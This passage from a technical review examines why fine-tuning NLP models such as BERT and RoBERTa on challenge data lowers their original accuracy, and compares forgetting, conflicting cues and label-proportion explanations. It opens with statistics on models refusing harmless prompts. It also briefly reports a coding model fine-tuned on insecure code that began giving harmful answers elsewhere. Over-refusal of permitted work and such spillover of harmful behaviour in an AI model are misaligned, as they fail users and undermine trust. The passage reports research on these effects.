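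With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from training on refusals to rewarding the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. The company reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness, especially on ambiguous requests. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also found little sign of a fixed tradeoff between the two. Across 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it answered harmful ones (r = −0.03). But the models differ in many other ways, so safety and helpfulness could still conflict when a developer trains a single model further.

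Evaluators now often measure both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. The safety index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 scores models on both. The index compares finished models, so it can't show how many harmless requests a model would have answered before its safety training.

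## Changes to training that separate forgetting from conflicting cues

Accuracy on the original data can fall for several reasons, and most experiments so far fit more than one of them. The explanations differ in which original examples the model should start to get wrong and in what should reduce the drop.

| Explanation | Original examples the model should lose | What should reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|
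| Conflicting cues | Those on which the cue gave the right label (it should gain some on which the cue was wrong) | Training data in which the cue predicts the label again |
| Catastrophic forgetting | All kinds, especially those it only just got right | Smaller changes to the parameters, or practice on old examples |
| Changed label proportions | Those with labels that are rare in the new data | Restoring the old proportions |
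| Neglect of unedited features | Those whose label depends on something the editors left alone | More varied edits |

More than one explanation can be true, and some of their predictions overlap. If negation is a cue for contradiction, a model that stops using it will lose accuracy mainly on contradictions, which looks much like the effect of changed label proportions. Keeping the parameters close to their old values should reduce any loss of accuracy, whatever the cause, because a model that barely changes will also keep using its cues. Neglect of unedited features has the least direct support. Joshi and He found it on edited test pairs, but it is still a hypothesis for ordinary test sets.

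### Mixing original examples back in

Adding ordinary examples to the challenge data is now a common precaution. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), for example, describes doing so when fine-tuning reward models, which score language models' answers. Román Jaimes's *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* compares training with and without ordinary examples and attributes the difference to forgetting.

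The experiment starts with ELECTRA-Small trained on SNLI. Román Jaimes scored every two-word phrase w in the training data for each label l:

score = log count(w, l) × log(P(l | w) / P(l))

Taking the logarithm of the count stops very common phrases such as "in the" from dominating the list. The top phrase for contradiction is "nobody is". Román Jaimes then sampled SNLI pairs containing the 20 highest-scoring phrases and had GPT-5 mini change each pair's label by editing only the premise. In one pair, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" became a contradiction when the edited premise put the boys' trampoline inside. Only edits that both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted went into the dataset. The dataset contains 14,631 original pairs and 14,631 edited ones, or 29,262 contrast examples in all.

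One copy of the model was trained further on the contrast examples alone, and another on the contrast examples plus 29,262 random SNLI pairs, redrawn for each of the three passes. Consistency is the share of original-edited pairs for which the model gets both versions right.

| Further training | SNLI validation accuracy | Contrast accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
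| Contrast examples only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Contrast and original examples | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

The original examples prevented about four fifths of the loss without lowering consistency. Román Jaimes concludes that the model trained on contrast examples alone had undergone catastrophic forgetting. The unchanged consistency is some evidence for this, because the model should have got fewer edited pairs right if the original examples had made it rely on the targeted phrases again. However, the consistency test has only 468 pairs, so its standard error is about 1.8 points and it could miss a small change.

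Two features of the training, however, should have limited forgetting. Half of the contrast examples are unedited SNLI pairs, so the model kept training on original data, although only on pairs with the telltale phrases. The learning rate was also a fiftieth of the one used in the original training.

The random SNLI pairs also made cues that the consistency test doesn't cover predictive again. Suppose 80% of the SNLI pairs containing some phrase outside the top 20 are labeled contradiction. In the contrast examples, each hypothesis occurs with two different labels, so the figure drops to about half. In the mixture it is about 65%. The targeted phrases regain much less predictive value. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in about 550,000 training pairs, so a random sample of 29,262 would contain it about 95 times, compared with probably several hundred times in the contrast examples. A model could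 therefore recover accuracy on SNLI by using other cues while its consistency on the targeted phrases stayed the same.

The edits also changed the label proportions. They turn entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other, so no edited pair is neutral. Román Jaimes notes that neutral examples therefore make up a sixth of the contrast validation set, compared with a third of SNLI. The same rule produced the training examples. A model that fully adjusted to these proportions would predict neutral over another label only when the evidence favoured it by more than 2.5 to 1. Mixing in SNLI pairs raises the neutral share to about a quarter and lowers that threshold to 1.5 to 1. If the whole loss of 5.3 points fell on neutral examples, accuracy on them would have dropped by about 16 points, which is less than the drop estimated for the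 INFOTABS model after training on edited hypotheses.

The two judges who checked the edits had instructions to treat each premise as a complete description of the scene, so that anything it doesn't mention is absent. This may have caused a further conflict. By that rule, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" would contradict "Two dogs are running through a field", because the premise doesn't mention a stick. SNLI's instructions list the pair as an example of neutral. Román Jaimes argues that SNLI generally follows this rule, but this example doesn't. If many of the edited contradictions depend on the rule, training on them would teach the model to answer "contradiction" where SNLI's label is neutral.

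SNLI accuracy also fell steadily as the number of contrast examples grew, but stayed nearly flat with mixing. Román Jaimes takes this as more evidence of forgetting, though every explanation in the table above predicts the same curves. The total amount of training, at least, can't be the cause, because the mixed model saw twice as many examples in each pass and lost less accuracy.

### Changing the model less

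A more direct way to limit forgetting is to hold the model close to its earlier state. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation, which pulls each parameter back towards its old value like a spring. The spring is stiffer for parameters that matter more to the old task. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, applied the method to challenge data. Their models minimise

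challenge loss + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures how sensitive the model's predictions on original data are to that parameter. Thorne and Vlachos estimated it from squared gradients on a sample of 2,000 original examples.

The main tests of the method used FEVER, a fact-verification dataset. The model reads a claim and a passage from Wikipedia, and decides whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. A model can often predict the label from the claim alone. RoBERTa scored 61.5% without the passage and 88.9% with it, where guessing would give about 33%. In the challenge set, each claim comes with one passage that supports it and another that refutes it, so the claim alone doesn't determine the label. About 700 of these examples were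 available for fine-tuning.

| Model and test | Before | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with the penalty | Trained on merged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, FEVER | 86.9 | 78.8 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| BERT, challenge set | 74.8 | 87.1 | 85.1 | 79.2 |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 88.1 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
| RoBERTa, challenge set | 78.3 | 91.0 | 89.6 | 87.0 |

The penalty prevented a little over 40% of BERT's loss and nearly half of RoBERTa's, but lowered their challenge accuracy by 2.0 and 1.4 points. A penalty that treated all parameters alike helped BERT less, leaving it at 79.9% on FEVER. Thorne and Vlachos chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on held-out challenge examples, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more of the original accuracy. When they compared many settings, models fine-tuned with the penalty lost less on FEVER for the same gain on the challenge set, so part of the loss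 from ordinary fine-tuning was avoidable.

However, the avoidable part may not be forgetting. The sensitivities Fᵢ come from the original data, where wording cues in the claims are useful, so the penalty also protects parameters the model uses for those cues. Thorne and Vlachos themselves attribute the loss to the lack of examples labelled "not enough information" in the challenge set.

Their experiment with antonyms supports this view. When they fine-tuned ESIM on the antonym stress test, which contains only contradictions, accuracy on MultiNLI fell almost to chance because the model had learned to predict only that label. With a suitable elastic weight consolidation penalty, the model still got nearly all of the antonym examples right and lost less accuracy on MultiNLI. The penalty can therefore reduce a loss whose cause is plainly the label proportions. On the numerical reasoning test,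 where the labels are balanced, MultiNLI accuracy fell from 77.9% to 75.4% without the penalty and to 76.8% with it.

Merging the challenge examples with FEVER's training data avoided the loss on FEVER. For BERT, it gave only about a third of the improvement on the challenge set, which Thorne and Vlachos attribute to challenge examples making up less than 1% of the total. RoBERTa got about two thirds of the improvement, so most of its gain did not require any loss on FEVER.

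Another way to disturb a model less is to train it on fewer, more carefully chosen challenge examples. Chen and Tanrikulu call their version cartographic inoculation. They trained a model for five passes on the misleading SQuAD passages, recorded its F1 on each example after every pass, and picked the examples whose scores varied most. A model that gets an example right after one pass and wrong after the next is presumably uncertain about it. The table gives F1 after one pass of further training on each selection.

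| Examples used | SQuAD | Misleading passages | Shuffled misleading passages | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 distracting | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

Chen and Tanrikulu found that ambiguous examples repaired the model better than a random selection did, and with fewer examples. But they also lowered F1 on SQuAD more, by 2.7 points compared with 2.1, although Chen and Tanrikulu conclude that ambiguous examples do less harm to the model's original accuracy.

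Comparing random and distracting examples is more informative about the cause. Chen and Tanrikulu count only 728 of the 1,787 passages as distracting, so a random sample includes many non-distracting passages, which may have protected the model as ordinary examples do. Without the non-distracting passages, F1 fell by 4.5 points on TriviaQA and 3.0 on SQuAD. The larger loss on TriviaQA again suggests some general damage.

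Research on language models suggests that forgetting and conflict are not fully separate. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines cases where a model gives a word in the training answer a low probability and confidently predicts a different one. Leaving these words out of training nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. The paper concludes that training on such conflicts causes most of the forgetting, and that fine-tuning itself causes little. Challenge data contain many of these conflicts, because their writers look for examples that a model gets wrong, often confidently. Correcting those errors could harm abilities unrelated to the cue. But the same remedy is hard to apply to challenge data, because leaving out the conflicting examples would remove most of what the data are meant to teach.

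Elastic weight consolidation resists change in every parameter that matters to the old task. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, block only one direction of change in each part of the network. They fine-tune a model once, find the direction in which each trained component changed most, then restart fine-tuning and remove that direction from every update. When they fine-tuned a coding model to write insecure code, it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Their method removed that side effect and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the coding task. It might also stop a model from learning a cue that runs through a whole challenge set, such as the position of the misleading sentence in SQuAD. The method relies on their stated assumption that the cue has a stronger and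 more uniform effect on training than the task itself.

### Losses without forgetting

A model that never trains on a second dataset can't forget the first, so experiments that remove a cue during a single round of training show how much the cue itself contributed to accuracy.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) separates forgetting from conflicting cues in an experiment with photographs of cats and dogs. Each image had eight artificial marks, such as a coloured patch in the corner or a tint, and each mark matched the correct label 95% of the time. An ordinarily trained network scored 99.9% on test images with the same marks, but 0% on the worst combination of misleading marks. When Alavi randomized all eight marks in the training images, accuracy on the worst combination rose to 68.6% and accuracy on the ordinary test images fell to 72.6%. Because the networks were trained from scratch, the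 labels stayed correct and balanced, and the animals were unchanged, only the loss of the cues can explain the 27-point fall. Alavi designed the marks to be much easier to learn than the animals, so real datasets should show smaller losses.

Randomizing only four of the marks lowered ordinary accuracy by less than a point, to 99.2%, but made the network more dependent on the other four. On images where only some of those four were misleading, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Testing on the original data would have revealed almost none of this shift from one cue to another, which Khani and Liang described in a linear model.

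In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) compared methods that discourage reliance on a known cue without adding challenge data. All of them use a cue-only model, which uses only features such as word overlap or the hypothesis. Product of experts multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of the cue-only model during training, so the main model has little left to learn from examples where the cue already gives the right label. At test time, the main model is used alone. Learned-mixin is a variant that also learns how much weight to give the cue-only model.

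Their own method, confidence regularization, keeps every example but makes the model less certain about those that the cue gives away. It first trains an ordinary model, called the teacher. If the teacher gives label j the probability pⱼ, and the cue-only model gives the correct label the probability β, then the main model trains towards

target for label j = pⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ pₖ^(1−β)

Suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If the cue is useless and β is close to 0, the targets stay almost the same. If β is 0.8, they become about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. The model still learns the label the teacher rated most likely, but with much less confidence.

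Evaluations of models trained not to rely on cues in the hypothesis come close to the best test for conflicting cues. MultiNLI's test set includes a "hard" subset of only those examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the whole test set and on that subset.

| Training method | Whole test set | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 76.8 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 | 79.8 |
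| Learned-mixin | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.1 | 78.3 |

All three methods raised accuracy on the hard examples and lowered it overall, so the losses must have come from the examples whose labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. If half of the test set were hard, for example, accuracy on the other half would have fallen from 92.4% to 85.8% with a product of experts and to 79.8% with learned-mixin. Conflicting cues would produce this pattern. Forgetting can't explain it, because the models trained only on MultiNLI.

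Utama and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a product of experts against word overlap. Most of the accuracy the model lost on MultiNLI was on examples that the cue-only model could solve. Adding the cue-only model back at test time restored the original accuracy, but it also brought back the poor performance on HANS. They suggest that the main model had too little incentive to learn from those examples, which effectively shrank its training set. If so, it lost accuracy partly because it hadn't learned another way to solve them.

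Confidence regularization somewhat supports this suggestion. When used to reduce reliance on word overlap, it raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, as much as the product of experts did, while accuracy on MultiNLI's development set stayed at 84.3%. BERT could evidently rely less on overlap without losing accuracy on the examples where overlap helped. It may still use overlap when nothing else in the example points to a different label, since accuracy depends only on the top label, not on the model's confidence in it.

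The method was less successful on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Confidence regularization lowered accuracy on true duplicates from 88.4% to 85.0% and raised accuracy on non-duplicates in PAWS, a challenge set of pairs with many shared words, from 9.8% to 19.8%. A product of experts had a larger effect on both, bringing them to 80.8% and 49.9%. Accuracy on Quora's non-duplicates changed by about a point with either technique. Word overlap alone can solve almost 80% of the Quora training examples, which leaves the model few examples from which to learn a better method.

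*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues. A language model proposes cues as short programs, such as one that checks whether more than half the words overlap, and statistical tests keep those that predict a label. A language model then removes each cue from real examples without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the classifier was using the cue. Of ten cues in MultiNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six.

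For each cue a model used, Ravuru and Srivastava formed equal-sized groups of MultiNLI examples for every combination of label and presence or absence of the cue. Of the training methods they compared using these groups, the most effective for BERT raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and kept original accuracy within 1.2 points of its earlier value. Fine-tuning the whole model on the balanced groups preserved original accuracy best, with a competitive score on HANS. This training keeps the three labels almost equally common and uses only real MultiNLI text, so it avoids two of the usual problems with challenge data. The small loss in original accuracy suggests that BERT needed these cues for few of its correct answers. But the balance is imperfect, because combining the groups can bring back one cue through examples chosen to balance another.

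Alavi reports an even smaller loss on MultiNLI from edits that keep the label. A language model rewrote examples in twelve ways, such as adding negation, changing names or reordering the text, and a separate classifier filtered out rewrites that seemed to change the label. With the rewrites added to its training data, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 84.5% on MultiNLI and rose from 59.0% to 64.7% on HANS. A product of experts designed around HANS's cues reached 69.8% on HANS but lost 1.3 points on MultiNLI. BERT trained with the rewrites still classified only 31.7% of the non-entailments in HANS correctly. It may have kept most of its reliance on word overlap, because the rewrites rarely resembled HANS's misleading pairs.

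### Tests that would separate the causes

Some of these explanations could be tested with little extra work in Román Jaimes's experiment. The hypothesis-only model in that study scored 61.6% on SNLI, so the original test examples can be split by whether that model labels them correctly. If the fine-tuned model lost accuracy only because it stopped using cues in the hypothesis, its accuracy should drop by at least 8.6 points on the 61.6% that the hypothesis-only model gets right, and stay the same or rise on the rest. Forgetting should lower accuracy on the rest at least as much as on the first group, because the model is probably less sure of those examples to begin with. Utama and colleagues' results for the hard subset of MultiNLI show the first pattern, but for methods that use no challenge data.

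It also helps to check whether the model used the cue before the extra training. Ravuru and Srivastava found that RoBERTa made no clear use of three contradiction cues that BERT did use, though both had trained on the same data. If RoBERTa lost accuracy after training on data that cancelled those cues, the loss could not come from giving them up.

Scores for each label would show whether accuracy fell on the labels that became rare, as it seems to have done after training on edited hypotheses for INFOTABS. A simple correction, which needs no retraining, is to multiply the model's probability for each label by that label's share of the original data, divide by its share of the new data, and rescale the results to add up to 1. For a model trained only on Román Jaimes's contrast examples, this would double the probability of neutral and multiply the other two by 0.8 before rescaling. If most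 of the lost accuracy came back, the most likely cause would be either the label proportions or the judges' strict rule about contradictions, which would have a similar effect.

Holding the label proportions fixed during training is a stronger test because it prevents the shift instead of correcting it afterwards. Román Jaimes could have done this by editing some premises to make the hypothesis neutral. The balanced groups in *UNMASK* come close to this design, but they consist of original examples, so they can't show how unfamiliar text affects a model. Neither test can detect whether a model has begun to rely less on features that editors left unchanged. To test that, researchers would have to group original examples by what determines the label, such as a number or a colour, and compare each group's drop in accuracy with the kinds of edit in the training data.

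A control model should also train further on the same number of new ordinary examples, with the same settings. If it loses as much accuracy as the model trained on challenge examples, the extra training caused the loss. Yamin and colleagues' change of answer format served a similar purpose for small transformers. *AMUN* (2025) includes a size-matched control for an image classifier, in which one model trains on two copies of some original images and another on one copy plus slightly altered versions. The altered images are labelled with the model's own wrong answers to make it forget particular images, so they aren't challenge examples in the sense used here. Even so, a model fine-tuned only on these mislabelled images stayed noticeably accurate, which shows that large numbers of conflicting labels don't always cause a collapse.

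Finally, researchers can test whether brief training on a few old examples restores the original accuracy. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that a model can perform worse without having lost the underlying knowledge, and cites earlier work in which such training undid the loss. The order of the INFOTABS challenge sets had a similar effect. With ordinary examples, though, a quick recovery could also mean that the model had gone back to its old cues. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing old examples in which the cue is equally common with every label. If training on these restored original accuracy and left challenge accuracy high, the model would have recovered something other than the cue. Using such examples would also improve Román Jaimes's mixing experiment, where the random SNLI pairs brought back practice, label balance and useful cues together.
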